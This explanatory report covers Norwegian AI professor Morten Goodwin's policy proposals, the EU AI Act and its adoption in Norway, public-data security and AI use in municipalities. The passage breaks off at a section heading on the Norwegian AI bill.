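# Morten Goodwin on AI Regulation, the EU AI Act and Norwegian AI Policy

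## Who is Morten Goodwin, and what is Norway deciding about AI?

Morten Goodwin is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Agder, a public university on Norway's southern coast, and one of the country's most active public explainers of the subject. Since at least 2019, when he gave advice to the minister for digitalisation, he has also offered views on which research the Norwegian state should fund, how public bodies use AI and what rules should apply to it.

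Norwegian governments have worked on the same questions over those years. They published a first national AI strategy in January 2020 and in 2023 promised at least one billion kroner for research on AI and digital technology. They are now trying to bring the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, into Norwegian law, although Norway is outside the Union and had no vote on the text. Norwegian ministers can decide fairly freely how to spend research money and run public services, but they mostly receive the rules for AI products from Brussels as a finished law.

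### Posts and research

Of Goodwin's posts, only his professorship at the University of Agder has recent confirmation. Digi.no's *Det er greit å bruke KI, så lenge du er ærlig på* (2026), which a university writer supplied to the technology news site in August 2026, introduces him as a professor there. His other posts appear in undated biographies. CAIR's *Work With Us*, the staff page of the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, lists him as the centre's co-founder and deputy director and as head of the applied AI group. It also lists a second professorship at OsloMet, a university in Oslo; in Norway, a second chair like this is normally part-time. Someone has edited the page fairly recently, since a colleague's entry mentions research that runs from 2026 to 2034. Goodwin probably still holds these posts, but the latest year in his own entry is 2023.

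He mainly researches deep neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal weights. He has more than 200 peer-reviewed papers, many on practical problems such as finding wounds and lice on farmed salmon, predicting crop yields, and telling individual pool frogs apart.

He has also written a good deal on the Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo, CAIR's director, created in 2018. A Tsetlin machine learns simple logical rules about which features of the data must be present or absent, and the rules vote on the answer. A person can read those rules and see why the program gave its answer, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. Goodwin and his co-authors have used the method to forecast dengue fever in the Philippines and to classify text, and in 2023 they compared it with neural networks for recommending products.

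In the same year NORA, the Norwegian AI research consortium, gave him its award. CAIR says the award recognises his contributions to the AI community, education and outreach, so it was for explaining AI at least as much as for research. The Norwegian AI community is also small. Granmo co-founded NORA, and Goodwin's own employer publishes the pages that describe him as one of the country's leading experts.

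### How he reaches the public

On an old profile page, Universitetet i Agder (the university's Norwegian name) credits him with about 100 popular science talks a year. CAIR gives the same figure, but includes radio and television appearances. Neither provides a tally, so both figures are best read as roughly two a week. According to the university, his primary focus in the talks is the potential of AI and the demystification of his field. As that focus would suggest, his work for a general audience spends more time on what AI can do than on where it goes wrong.

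One example is the "KI-skole" ("AI school"), a series Goodwin wrote for the higher education newspaper Khrono. A University of Agder course page lists the first six parts, published between 12 January and 10 March 2025. The fifth is about how AI can fool its user, and the others cover everyday uses, phrasing requests, choosing tools, help with language and illustrations, and AI as a researcher's personal assistant. The series ran to eleven parts and became the basis of his *Håndbok i kunstig intelligens* ("Handbook of artificial intelligence"), a book for students and university staff. In *Problematisk håndbok i kunstig intelligens*, Holme and Espeland (2026) judged the book's treatment of ethics seriously inadequate.

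Goodwin also presents a weekly podcast with Maren Thormodsæter Lyngroth, which has 144 episodes according to Rephonic's directory listing, *Kunstig intelligens med Morten Goodwin*. Many episodes follow the news, such as the release of OpenAI's video generator Sora. Others discuss broader questions, such as whether the language model GPT-4 showed hints of general intelligence, or how AI might help with the climate crisis despite the energy it consumes. In November 2023 he joined a panel of almost two hours on AI's dangers and opportunities, Vett og vitenskap's *Om farer og muligheter med kunstig intelligens* (2023). The other guests included Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

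In the August 2026 article, Goodwin and Elisabeth Asser, an associate professor at the university with a doctorate on AI and ethics, sorted uses of AI by traffic light colour. They rated spell-checking green, summarising an article that one ought to have read yellow, and writing the first draft of a personal speech red. Goodwin argued that the user is to blame for a poor result, just as nobody blames the hammer when a carpenter misuses his tools and the house comes out crooked.

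Asser partly accepted the point, but replied that a hammer does not tell the carpenter where to put the nail, whereas a language model comes with an understanding of the world that its user cannot see. Her reply is a good one, and it matters outside the classroom because the EU AI Act places many of its heaviest duties on the toolmaker. But Goodwin was talking about writing, and it would be a stretch to treat the hammer comparison as a position on regulation.

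### His interests

Goodwin co-founded the company AI Experts, so he has a commercial stake in the field as well as an academic one. His title there is chief scientific officer according to CAIR, and leading researcher according to the older university profile.

Goodwin's academic stake is easier to quantify. CAIR lists seven named projects with outside funding that he leads or has a significant role in. Their total budgets add up to 149 million kroner. More than half of that is the 80 million kroner budget of the Norwegian AI Cloud, a project to build computing facilities for training advanced AI. The next largest, Fjong, at 23.4 million, aims to automate planning information and building permits. The other projects include work on grain production, coastal video and disease in fish. Seven doctoral projects with companies and public bodies add another 4 million each.

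The programme names are those of the Research Council of Norway, the state's main research funder. The 149 million covers whole project budgets, which partners share, so it did not all go to Goodwin or his group. Companies also usually pay part of the cost of the Council's innovation projects.

Still, he works in a field that gains directly when the state spends more on AI research. The clearest case is "compute", the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, because a professor who asks the state for more of it is asking for something his own projects use. The advice may still be right, since the people who know what Norwegian researchers lack are mostly the researchers themselves. But unlike his remarks on, say, honesty about AI-written text, his requests for funding need support from somebody with less to gain.

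### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels by how much harm their use could do, and the duties grow with the risk.

The top category covers uses that the Act has banned outright in the EU since 2 February 2025. *Why does Norway need its own AI law?*, an explainer from UiT The Arctic University of Norway featuring the AI researcher Eirik Agnalt Østmo, gives the example of a system that ranks people as good or bad citizens by their behaviour.

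High-risk systems, such as a program that helps a bank decide who gets a mortgage, rank below the banned ones and are legal under strict requirements. Their makers have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and design it so that a human can oversee it. The rules are strict because a program trained on past decisions can pick up the prejudices in them and apply them to everyone it assesses. Østmo's university cites Apple's credit card, which came under investigation in 2019 over lower credit limits for women.

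The third level, limited risk, mostly requires openness. For example, a company that runs a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The fourth level is minimal risk, for which the Act adds no specific requirements. Most AI systems in use are at this level, including film suggestions on a streaming service.

The rules depend largely on how AI is used, and less on the underlying technology. A bank could use the same language model to answer questions about opening hours and to assess loan applicants, but the loan product would carry far heavier duties. Companies that develop large models that can serve many purposes must also follow a separate set of rules, which cover transparency and copyright, among other things.

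*Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, a March 2025 press release from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, argued that the Act will do little to hold back innovation because there are relatively few high-risk systems. The release gives no count, and a count would not settle the matter, because lending and hiring are ordinary activities and a handful of systems can reach a large share of the population. Østmo defends the rules on different grounds, arguing that without them technology companies will decide for themselves what is acceptable. People who worry about the Act tend to reply with examples from medicine, where strict rules might delay a tool that helps doctors find disease, and both sides could be right about different systems.

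### Why Norway adopts a law it did not vote on

Norwegians rejected membership of what is now the EU in two referendums, in 1972 and 1994. Norway instead belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement that lets it, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market. In return, the three countries follow the same market rules as EU members and are expected to adopt new EU laws that concern the market.

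Norwegian officials and experts can comment while the European Commission prepares a proposal. The EU's member states and the European Parliament then decide whether to adopt it, and Norway has no vote. Afterwards, a joint committee of the EU and the three EEA countries outside it agrees to add the law to the EEA Agreement, and the Storting, Norway's parliament, passes any national legislation needed. Norway can refuse, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement, which is a lot to risk over one regulation. In 2011 a Norwegian government announced that it would refuse an EU directive on postal services, but its successor dropped the objection two years later.

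The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that EEA countries must adopt unchanged except for adaptations agreed by the joint committee. Norway has already done this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. According to *AI laws and regulation in Norway*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the Norwegian Personal Data Act simply incorporates it. The Norwegian AI bill is meant to do the same for the AI Act. The Storting can decide which agencies enforce the rules and settle some matters that the Act leaves to each country, but it cannot, for example, reclassify mortgage decisions as low-risk. The explainer from UiT The Arctic University of Norway therefore slightly overstates Norway's freedom when it calls the bill the country's "own AI law".

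There is a commercial argument for going along with this. A Norwegian company that sells an AI system in Germany has to follow the Act there whatever the Storting decides, and a second set of rules at home would only add to its costs. Trade minister Cecilie Myrseth made a similar point in the March 2025 release, welcoming common rules as a help to Norwegian companies competing in Europe.

### The Norwegian bodies

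The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance leads the work. In March 2025 its minister, Karianne Tung, announced that the ministry would send out a draft law for comment before the summer. She said she wanted the law in force from late summer 2026, but Norway has since missed that date.

In the same announcement, the government said the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) would coordinate supervision of the AI Act and act as Norway's contact point with EU bodies. Nkom was until then best known for overseeing telephone, internet and postal services. The authorities responsible for particular sectors would supervise AI in their own areas. Norsk akkreditering, a smaller agency, would accredit, or formally approve, the organisations that test and certify products.

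Datatilsynet, the data protection authority, supervises compliance with the GDPR, so it already oversees how AI systems handle information about identifiable people. It also runs a "sandbox", a scheme in which organisations try out AI projects with its guidance.

KI-Norge ("AI Norway"), a unit within the government's digitalisation agency, Digdir, has the role of advising and encouraging. Its job is to connect companies, researchers and public bodies, and to offer a new AI sandbox that the government hopes will help start-ups and smaller firms in particular. The government has put promotion and supervision in separate agencies but asked them to cooperate, and Nkom and Datatilsynet both contribute to KI-Norge's guidance.

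Until the Norwegian AI bill takes effect, Nkom has a role under the EU AI Act but no Norwegian AI law to enforce. Older laws cover part of the ground. CMS lists the GDPR, the Working Environment Act, which limits how employers may monitor their staff and forbids discrimination, and the rules on medical devices, which set safety requirements for AI in health care. A Norwegian bank that uses a program to sort loan applicants today answers to Datatilsynet for its use of their personal data, but the AI Act's requirements for such programs do not yet bind it in Norway.

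## What has he asked the Norwegian state to fund and build?

Goodwin's fullest list of requests to the state is in a set of slides from 2019, *Innspel til regjeringas arbeid med nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*. Nikolai Astrup, then minister for digitalisation, was collecting advice for Norway's first national AI strategy. When he visited, Goodwin asked for accessible data, powerful compute, flexible funding, good education, ethical algorithms and national cooperation. The slides are undated, but the file name points to 12 March. They are notes for a talk, often with two or three words to a line, so they usually show what he wanted but not why.

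Less than three weeks later, the science faculty at the University of Oslo (UiO) sent Astrup a longer memo, *Første innspill til strategien for kunstig intelligens* (2019). The two lists overlap a good deal, which helps separate Goodwin's own ideas from those other Norwegian AI researchers shared. The overlap is also a reason not to credit him with what the government did later, since ministers were hearing much of the same from others.

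### Data

Goodwin listed Google, Facebook and the exercise app Strava under "data today", followed by the line "nationalise public data". Public bodies already own that data, so he probably meant gathering it for common use, though he did not say so. He wanted researchers and innovators to have easier access to data, for example in health and the public sector, and he wanted the data to be anonymised and comply with the GDPR. He named the US state of Rhode Island as a model, with the note "anonymous, partly synthetic". Synthetic data are artificial records that follow the patterns of real ones without describing real people.

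Like Goodwin, UiO asked for open data, but it added a point that is not in his slides. The most effective AI methods of 2019 learned from labelled examples, and labelling was often manual and expensive. Publishing a register would therefore not be enough to make it useful for training.

The Norwegian government went a long way towards both in *A good basis for AI*, a chapter of its 2020 strategy. The chapter made sharing public data a goal, and promised a resource centre for data sharing and a platform that would give researchers access to health data. It also described a synthetic version of the National Registry that the tax authorities were building, with invented people and simulated events, so that companies could test their software without using anyone's personal details.

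Access is hard to widen, according to the same chapter, because public agencies often collect personal data under a law that allows only one purpose, and they need a new legal basis before using the data for another. Goodwin's request therefore depended on changes in the law as well as on money. By 2024, he was himself warning about open data.

### A CERN for AI

Goodwin's most ambitious idea concerned computing power. On the slide, he wrote "European large centre", followed by "physics = CERN" and "AI = Norway", with a question mark. CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. He seems to have been suggesting a similar arrangement for AI, with Norway as host, but he gave no size, price or site. The slide ends with "DeepMind", the name of the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, but he did not explain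 why.

UiO had a more modest wish, for Norway to build national machines and avoid depending on cloud services from Google or Amazon. It described an acute shortage of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and pointed to Finland, which was planning a system with 320 modern ones. The two universities agreed that Norwegian researchers needed more compute, but only Goodwin raised the possibility of hosting a centre for all of Europe.

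Both universities stood to gain from new machines. The Norwegian Government would have to pay for them, so its partial agreement matters more. It acknowledged that national resources were too small for some fields, and that large international centres could have up to 100 times the capacity. But its examples were astrophysics and marine research, and it thought many projects could manage with local machines or rented cloud capacity. It did not promise a new supercomputer, only to consider staying in EuroHPC, the European partnership for supercomputing.

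Norway got a new supercomputer, Olivia, in 2025. It is the country's most powerful and cost more than 200 million kroner, according to Industritorget's *Superdatorn Olivia stärker nordisk AI*. Sigma2, the public company that runs national computing for research, bought it. According to Sigma2's *Norway can invest in AI research with a new national supercomputer*, it has 304 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Stephan Oepen, a professor of informatics in Oslo, called expanded GPU capacity a prerequisite for developing large Norwegian language models. Olivia resolves much of the complaint from 2019, but it falls far short of a European centre, since the leading AI companies train their models on many thousands of chips.

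Norwegian researchers use machines abroad for anything bigger. Sigma2's *Norwegian Language Technology Scales Up with Access to Europe’s Largest Supercomputers* (2025) describes how the University of Oslo's language technology group gained access to the four largest EuroHPC machines by joining OpenEuroLLM, a project that builds open models for European languages. The machines are in Finland, Italy, Germany and Spain. Europe has built something like the shared facility Goodwin had in mind, but spread it over several countries. Norwegian scientists can use the largest machines even though none of them is in Norway, which weakens the case for paying to host such a facility.

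Norway has meanwhile attracted a lot of private computing, but commercial data centres sell their capacity to customers and have no obligation to researchers. Some money does reach universities. Eidum (2025), in *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*, reported that Aker Nscale would put 100 million kroner over ten years into AI expertise in Narvik and the north.

The obstacle is electricity. Viseth (2026) reported in *Datasentre kan bli framtidens hjørnesteinsbedrifter* that 130 data centres were waiting for a grid connection by June 2026. Their combined demand was more than 11,000 megawatts, about a third of Norway's hydropower capacity. Bulk, a data centre company, wants to build a giant one in Vennesla, a short drive from Goodwin's university.

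In the 2020 strategy, the government advertised lower electricity costs and tax relief to attract such companies. But in September 2026 the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, concluded that data centres use a great deal of power and create little local value, according to *Ny rapport* (Bredin and Løndal, 2026). In November ministers announced that they wanted controlled growth of "socially useful" data centres, but they did not yet know which ones would qualify, according to *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* (Tveitdal, 2026). A public research centre presumably would, though it would still need power that other users want. Goodwin seems not to have commented publicly on data centres, so it is unclear whether he would still want Norway to host a European one.

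### Norwegian language models

Goodwin's slides do not mention language and include nothing equivalent to the state's best-known AI project of 2026. The request for that project came from UiO, which argued that a small language community has to adapt the technology itself, through its universities and public bodies, however much Google and Facebook spend.

In 2023 the government asked the National Library to find out whether copyrighted text makes Norwegian language models better, and how to pay its owners. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an opinion piece by the heads of three organisations for rights holders, publishers and non-fiction authors, reports that the library's project, Mímir, showed that newspapers and books did improve the models. It also reports that in 2025 the government granted 45 million kroner for an agreement that let the library train on newspaper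 text from the start of 2026. The media companies' association, MBL, announced only in November that the newspapers' money was ready to be paid out (*Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!*, 2026).

The library launched the resulting models on 10 August 2026. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, they cover bokmål and nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian, and public bodies and private companies may use them freely. The government's commission to the library also includes the Sami languages.

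The launch prompted what seems to be Goodwin's only later public comment on any of these investments. Aas and Larsen (2026) reported in the newspaper Klassekampen, in *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene*, that he believed the models could make a difference. This cautious endorsement is probably the right level of enthusiasm. Jon Atle Gulla directs NorwAI, a research centre that released its own Norwegian models in May 2024. In *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*, he reported that several organisations had found those models generally unable to replace the big international ones, and added that they were never intended to. Norwegian models are more likely to help where good nynorsk matters, or where an organisation wants to run a model on its own machines.

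The new models, called Borealis 2.0, start from a base model made by Google, as Nygård-Hansen (2026) pointed out in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*. A base model has already learned from enormous amounts of general text, and the library trains it further. This is far cheaper than starting from nothing, and it is sensible for a country with 304 new GPUs. But Norway still relies on an American company for the most expensive part, so Nygård-Hansen called the launch an important step and real digital sovereignty a distant goal.

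Books were supposed to come next. Kopinor and the library have negotiated an agreement, but the government's budget proposal for 2027, presented on 7 October, does not fund it. The proposal does fund a second year of newspaper text. Representatives of people who would be paid under the agreement wrote the opinion piece, so one would expect a protest. Their argument is still reasonable, because books contain long connected reasoning and specialist knowledge that newspapers mostly lack, and the library's own tests had included books.

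### Research money

Goodwin complained that applications for research funding from the Research Council and the EU are "heavy". He wanted money reserved for basic research, meaning research with no immediate use in view, and a short path from idea to project. He also asked for something like a *Næringsphd* for basic research. Under the existing *Næringsphd* scheme, the Research Council supports a company whose employee takes a doctorate on a subject the company needs. Goodwin did not explain how such a scheme would work for research that no company needs yet.

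UiO also wanted more money for AI but did not complain about the application process, so that complaint is more his own. Others have since made the same complaint. The day before Aas and Larsen's article, Klassekampen reported that two left-wing parties, Rødt and SV, thought academics spent too much of their resources writing applications.

The government's 2020 strategy partly supports Goodwin's request for basic research. In it, the government wrote that projects combining good AI research with advanced applications had a strong chance of winning grants, which suggests that projects on methods alone were less likely to win them. The government promised to strengthen basic research in information technology through the Research Council.

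The main new funding was the AI billion, announced in the summer of 2023. In February 2024 the Research Council's board decided to spend most of it on a few large centres. The Council's press release, *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (Forskningsrådet, 2024), gives the budget as 850 million kroner for four to six centres, each lasting five years. The rest could go to activities such as research schools and international cooperation.

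By Goodwin's standard, the process was slow. Applicants had to submit an outline by 7 June 2024 and, if the Council approved it, a full application by 15 January 2025, according to Forskningsrådet's *Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (2024). The Council picked the winners later in 2025, about two years after the government announced the money. It received 122 outlines and then 50 full applications, with more than 600 organisations behind them. The Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* names the six winners, so the other 44 full applications were unsuccessful in that round.

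This is defensible, because each centre could get up to 200 million kroner, and few people would want the state to award that much on the basis of a short form. The Council also published the outlines and gave groups the seven months between the deadlines to find each other and merge. That served the last of Goodwin's six requests, stronger national cooperation, which he had listed without elaborating. The two wishes conflict, because it takes time to assemble universities, companies and public agencies from all over the country. Norwegian institutions, including the University of Agder, were also cooperating before he asked for it, having set up the NORA consortium in 2018.

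He was less successful in seeking dedicated money for basic research, as the call reserved no separate sum for it. The government wanted the billion to cover the effects of technology on society, new digital technology, and innovation in business and the public sector. Forskningsrådet reported that about 30 per cent of the outlines took technology as their starting point. Some basic research will certainly go on in the centres, for instance on robots that can transfer skills from one machine to another. In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, Irgens and Krogh, a senior adviser and the rector at OsloMet, had welcomed the money but raised a similar worry, that Norway would put too little weight on helping to develop the technology. They also called the 2020 strategy a failure.

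The allocation to the centres has at least grown. In *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, given in June 2026, the research minister, Aasland (2026), put it at 1.3 billion kroner, about 50 percent more than the budget set in 2024.

The University of Agder is a partner in two of the six centres but leads none. One, led from Bergen and Trondheim, studies how people and AI systems can learn together. The other, led from Oslo, is about AI and creativity, including copyright. The Research Council of Norway also lists the Norwegian AI Cloud, which has the same name as one of Goodwin's projects, as a partner in the creativity centre. The partners listed are institutions, so the lists do not show whether Goodwin himself takes part.

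### Teaching and ethics

Goodwin wanted universities to teach AI in non-technical as well as technical subjects, and to link education, research and innovation closely. UiO emphasised mathematics, statistics and informatics, and wanted students to learn the methods behind AI rather than just use finished software. A country can do both, and Norway had begun to. By the time of the 2020 strategy, medical students in Bergen could take an introduction to AI, and universities planned more than 350 additional study places in AI, robotics and data science compared with 2017. The government asked institutions to include AI in other programmes where relevant, but could do little more than ask because Norwegian universities design their own courses.

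Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, students in every subject have used AI whether or not anyone teaches it. Goodwin's contribution to teaching them is a handbook that mostly covers how to use finished software. Holme and Espeland objected that it shows readers how to have ChatGPT write a reflection text, which their university college sometimes uses for assessment. Goodwin replied that showing what AI can do is not the same as encouraging people to cheat. The criticism is a little awkward for him because in 2019 he had also asked for professional ethics in computing courses. The state has not settled the matter, and Aasland expects a report from an expert committee on AI in higher education in late 2026.

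Goodwin wanted Norway to champion AI that protects privacy, does not discriminate and makes decisions that can be explained. Explanations matter in public administration because Norwegian law obliges officials to give reasons for decisions about individuals. This was possible with the automated systems of 2020 because programmers had written the regulations into them as rules, but a system that has learned from examples may have no such rules. The Norwegian Government therefore promised to set transparency requirements for new public systems that use AI.

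Official ambition comes closest to his own on this request. Aasland told the NORA conference that Norway aims to be at the forefront of safe and ethical use of AI. Some of the money has gone towards that aim, since one of the six centres, led by the University of Oslo, works on fair and interpretable AI. It is a little surprising that the University of Agder (UiA) is not on the centre's list of research partners, given its work on the Tsetlin machine, which produces readable rules. UiA's *Investing 35 million in green and democratic AI technology* describes a project, led by Ole-Christoffer Granmo, with the regional bank Sparebanken Sør to develop a fairer and less polluting alternative to the AI that the big technology companies use.

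## What does he say about public data and the public sector's use of AI?

In 2019 Goodwin wanted the Norwegian state to make public data easier to use. In August 2024 he warned that open public data, which anyone may read and reuse, threatens Norway's security when combined with AI. He called this a paradox, because he wants as much public data as possible for his research and people who wish Norway harm want the same data. He has said much less about how public bodies should use AI.

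### Pooling public data

In 2019, Goodwin wrote that the state should "nationalise public data", directly beneath the names of Google, Facebook and Strava. He most likely meant that private companies had built huge collections of data, and that the state should build one too from the records of its many agencies and municipalities.

Rhode Island, the example he holds up, fits this reading. By then the state had linked anonymised records from many of its agencies in one research database, which may be what he was thinking of.

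The anonymisation he asked for is difficult under the GDPR, which treats data as anonymous only if nobody can reasonably work out who the people in them are. Deleting the names is not enough, because an age and a diagnosis may still identify someone in a municipality of 900 inhabitants.

A national data pool could do harm even if no outsider misused it. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *What happens when artificial intelligence is used in public administration?*, a state that can compile more data about its citizens becomes better at predicting and controlling what they do, which shifts power from them to the state. The concern is greatest with agencies like NAV, the labour and welfare administration, which decides who receives benefits. Anonymisation addresses this concern as long as the pool is used only for research. But officials who want to predict a particular claimant's behaviour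 need to know who the claimant is, so they would have a reason to ask for the names to be restored.

### The 2024 warning

Goodwin's university, the University of Agder, turned a warning from an episode of his podcast into an article, *Open data threatens Norway's security*. It covers five kinds of data that Norwegian public bodies publish. Maps of infrastructure such as bridges and power grids, and data on traffic and travel, could help someone plan an attack. Staff directories and records of public contracts could help a fraudster pose as a colleague or a supplier. Official correspondence can reveal internal procedures and security measures, or supply material for discrediting politicians.

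He then named eight threats: spying on the state, on companies and on the armed forces; attacks on computer systems and on critical infrastructure; attempts to manipulate public opinion and elections; and invasion of privacy, where AI builds detailed profiles of individuals.

Open data matters more to some of these than to others. Companies do not put their trade secrets in public registers, and a program that looks for weaknesses in software relies far more on the software itself than on public information such as a staff directory. The warning is most convincing for fraud and physical infrastructure, where public records contain facts that an attacker would otherwise have to collect.

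The argument depends on a step that the article mostly leaves implicit. A public body usually publishes records because it judges them harmless, and taken alone they usually are. Someone who combined them with records from ten other bodies might learn much more, but for a long time this was slow work, because a person had to find the files, match names and places across different formats, and read thousands of documents. The labour required gave Norway some unplanned protection. AI can now read the documents and match the records with very little labour, so the same publications carry more risk than when officials approved them.

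Strava is a good example of how combined data can reveal more than individual records. In January 2018, people noticed that the company's public map of its users' exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases, although no single jog had revealed much. Goodwin did not make this point when he put Strava on his slide a year later, but presented it simply as a company with data.

The article gives little evidence. It contains no experiment and no case in which an attacker used AI on Norwegian open data, and Goodwin proposes no specific rule in it. Communications staff at the University of Agder wrote the text, which the university issued as a press release on 8 August 2024 and also paid to publish on Science Norway, a research news site it partly owns. The quotations are Goodwin's, but no independent journalist seems to have pressed him on them.

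Others have raised the same concern with less of a publicity motive. Lysne, Strümke and Riegler (2022) had already written in the newspaper Aftenposten that data gathered from open sources are not harmless (*Data samlet fra åpne kilder er ikke ufarlig*). Seven weeks before Goodwin's warning, Nikander, Jama and Tenkanen (2024) examined the security risks of open map data in the scholarly paper *Threats Related to Open Geospatial Data in the Uncertain Geopolitical Environment*, while acknowledging that open data makes society more transparent.

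So the risk is probably real, but its size is unclear. A foreign intelligence service already employs analysts who can combine records, and AI saves it money. AI may make a bigger difference to fraudsters and small groups that could never have afforded analysts.

### Open when possible, protected when necessary

The Norwegian government published a national digitalisation strategy in September 2024, a month after Goodwin's warning. Its chapter *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas* includes the principle that data should be "open when possible and protected when necessary". Goodwin could accept that principle, since he has never asked for all data to be open or for all of it to be closed.

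Under the strategy, each organisation decides which of its own data to share and which to protect. This is a problem because the mapping authority can judge its maps and a transport agency its traffic counts, but neither is well placed to judge what the two reveal together. The chapter's section on data also treats protection mostly as a question of privacy. Its section on AI mentions that people could use AI to attack important national infrastructure, but the government did not connect this risk with the data it wanted to open.

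Sharing more public data has been official policy for years. In a letter to Stortinget, the responsible minister wrote that the government wanted as many datasets as possible to be open, while respecting rights such as privacy. The minister reported that the national data catalogue had grown by 38 per cent, from 1,206 datasets in July 2020 to 1,665 in February 2023, although registering a dataset there does not by itself make it open. The OECD ranked Norway fourth of 33 countries in 2023 for how well its public sector uses data.

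The government still thought this was too little. According to the strategy, only four in ten private companies used public data in 2023. Ministers promised a new data sharing act and a national council to decide which datasets to prioritise.

Riksrevisjonen, the National Audit Office, investigated data sharing between public bodies in 2023 and found national governance and coordination inadequate. The auditors wanted the authorities to make sharing and reuse work better, so their criticism appears to come from the opposite side to Goodwin's. The parliamentary committee that handled the audit repeated the official view that better-coordinated and more tailored public services require more sharing, in Stortinget's *Innstilling frå kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Riksrevisjonens undersøkelse av myndighetenes tilrettelegging*.

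But the finding also supports Goodwin's case. The auditors pointed out that sharing and privacy can conflict, and two agencies told them that development projects often assess privacy badly or too late. The 2024 strategy adds that public bodies have been slow to get an overview of the data they hold. Without that overview, they can hardly work out what an outsider could do with all of it. The planned council might be a sensible place to consider combinations of datasets, but the government described its job as getting the most value out of public data.

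Swedish law goes further. It lets public bodies open data for reuse only if this poses no risk to national security, but leaves them to decide what counts as a risk. The Swedish mapping authority took this question to FOI, the country's defence research agency, where Winterdahl (2026) addressed how to assess open map data in *Öppna geodata*. A similar rule in Norway would need a similar assessment method.

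### Would restricted access satisfy both positions?

Goodwin describes the paradox in the article but does not resolve it. The obvious compromise would be to anonymise the data and let approved researchers see more of it than the general public. An analysis of this idea follows, though he has not proposed it as an answer to his warning.

Anonymising the data, his safeguard from 2019, does fairly little about the dangers he described in 2024. It helps against profiling because it protects people, but data about a bridge contain no personal details to remove. Synthetic data have a similar weakness. An artificial set of journeys is useful to a traffic researcher only if it reproduces the real rush hours, and an attacker could then use it to learn when the roads are full. Someone with enough other records can also sometimes identify people in anonymised data, and AI makes such matching easier.

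Restricting access would help more with maps and traffic data. Agencies could publish rough versions and give the details to users they have checked. Researchers would probably cope, but the innovators Goodwin also wanted to help in 2019 would have to apply and wait. Restrictions would also come too late for data already published, since people keep their copies, and satellite images would still show where the bridges are.

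Limiting access to approved readers suits contracts and official correspondence badly, because it would give the authorities a say in who checks their work. Norwegians can ask to see official documents without giving a reason, and authorities can refuse only on grounds set out in law. This lets anyone check how officials spend money and reach decisions. Better controls on invoices would deal with much of the fraud Goodwin worries about and leave the contracts public.

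### AI in public services

A case in Tromsø, the largest city in northern Norway, shows why this kind of openness is useful. In late 2024 the municipality had to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid state administration. In February 2025 it presented a report of about 120 pages in support of closing schools and kindergartens. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1009*, several of the report's sources did not exist, including a book it attributed to the Norwegian professor Thomas Nordahl. Officials admitted they had used generative AI to help write the report, the municipality's chief executive accepted responsibility, and the closure plan was suspended.

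In an account of its methods, the local newspaper iTromsø (2026) explained that it had obtained several hundred pages of chat logs, which revealed poor control over how officials had used ChatGPT. The logs are much like the official correspondence on Goodwin's list of risky data. The journalists also built an AI platform to go through material for their investigation. Goodwin worried that attackers could quickly read large amounts of official records, but the same ability helped the newspaper examine its own municipality.

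The consultancy PwC evaluated the report and blamed the organisation more than the software. It found that project management had been weak, staff had not followed existing guidelines, and the municipality had started using AI before it was ready. PwC found no grounds for claiming that the invented sources had affected the proposal's conclusion. That is somewhat reassuring about the proposal's substance, but residents could not have known this when they were asked to accept the closures. PwC agreed that the errors could damage trust.

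Goodwin does not seem to have commented publicly on the Tromsø case, or on AI in municipalities or at NAV. His most relevant remarks are in the August 2026 Digi.no article, where he and Elisabeth Asser argued that the problem with AI-written text is that people hide their use of AI. They were not discussing public bodies. In the Tromsø case, a front-page note disclosing the use of ChatGPT would have alerted readers, but somebody would still have had to look up the books the report cited.

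On health care, he is on record as asking only for better access to data, but not as saying how hospitals should use AI. Andersen and Corneliussen (2022) thank him for helping with their report on AI in the public sector, without specifying what he contributed. Fjong, his project on building permits, connects him more directly to the sector's use of AI. Norwegian municipalities issue these permits, so he has a professional interest in how they use AI, though he has said little about it.

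Later, in September 2026, a humanist youth organisation gave the municipality of Asker, near Oslo, its annual anti-prize for a lack of critical thinking, after an official decision by Asker cited a court ruling invented by AI (*Asker kommune vinner anti-pris for KI-bommert*, Stokke, 2026). This is arguably worse than the error in Tromsø, which was in a proposal still open to public comment. *Tre av fire har tatt i bruk kunstig intelligens* (Wien, 2026) covers a survey which found that three in four municipalities now use AI, though most use it only to a limited extent.

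The state has encouraged agencies to adopt AI without always checking that they have controls in place. In its 2024 strategy, the Norwegian Government wanted 80 per cent of government agencies to have adopted AI in 2025 and all of them by 2030. These targets apply to central government, so they did not bind Tromsø or Asker, but an agency could meet them and still make the same mistakes as those two did. In a separate audit of AI in central government, Riksrevisjonen found that agencies followed the ethical principles for responsible AI to varying degrees and needed control mechanisms to ensure responsible use. It also found that access to high-quality data was inadequate, as Goodwin had complained in 2019.

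## What rules does he want for AI, and what does he say about the EU AI Act?

### The Norwegian AI bill in December 2026

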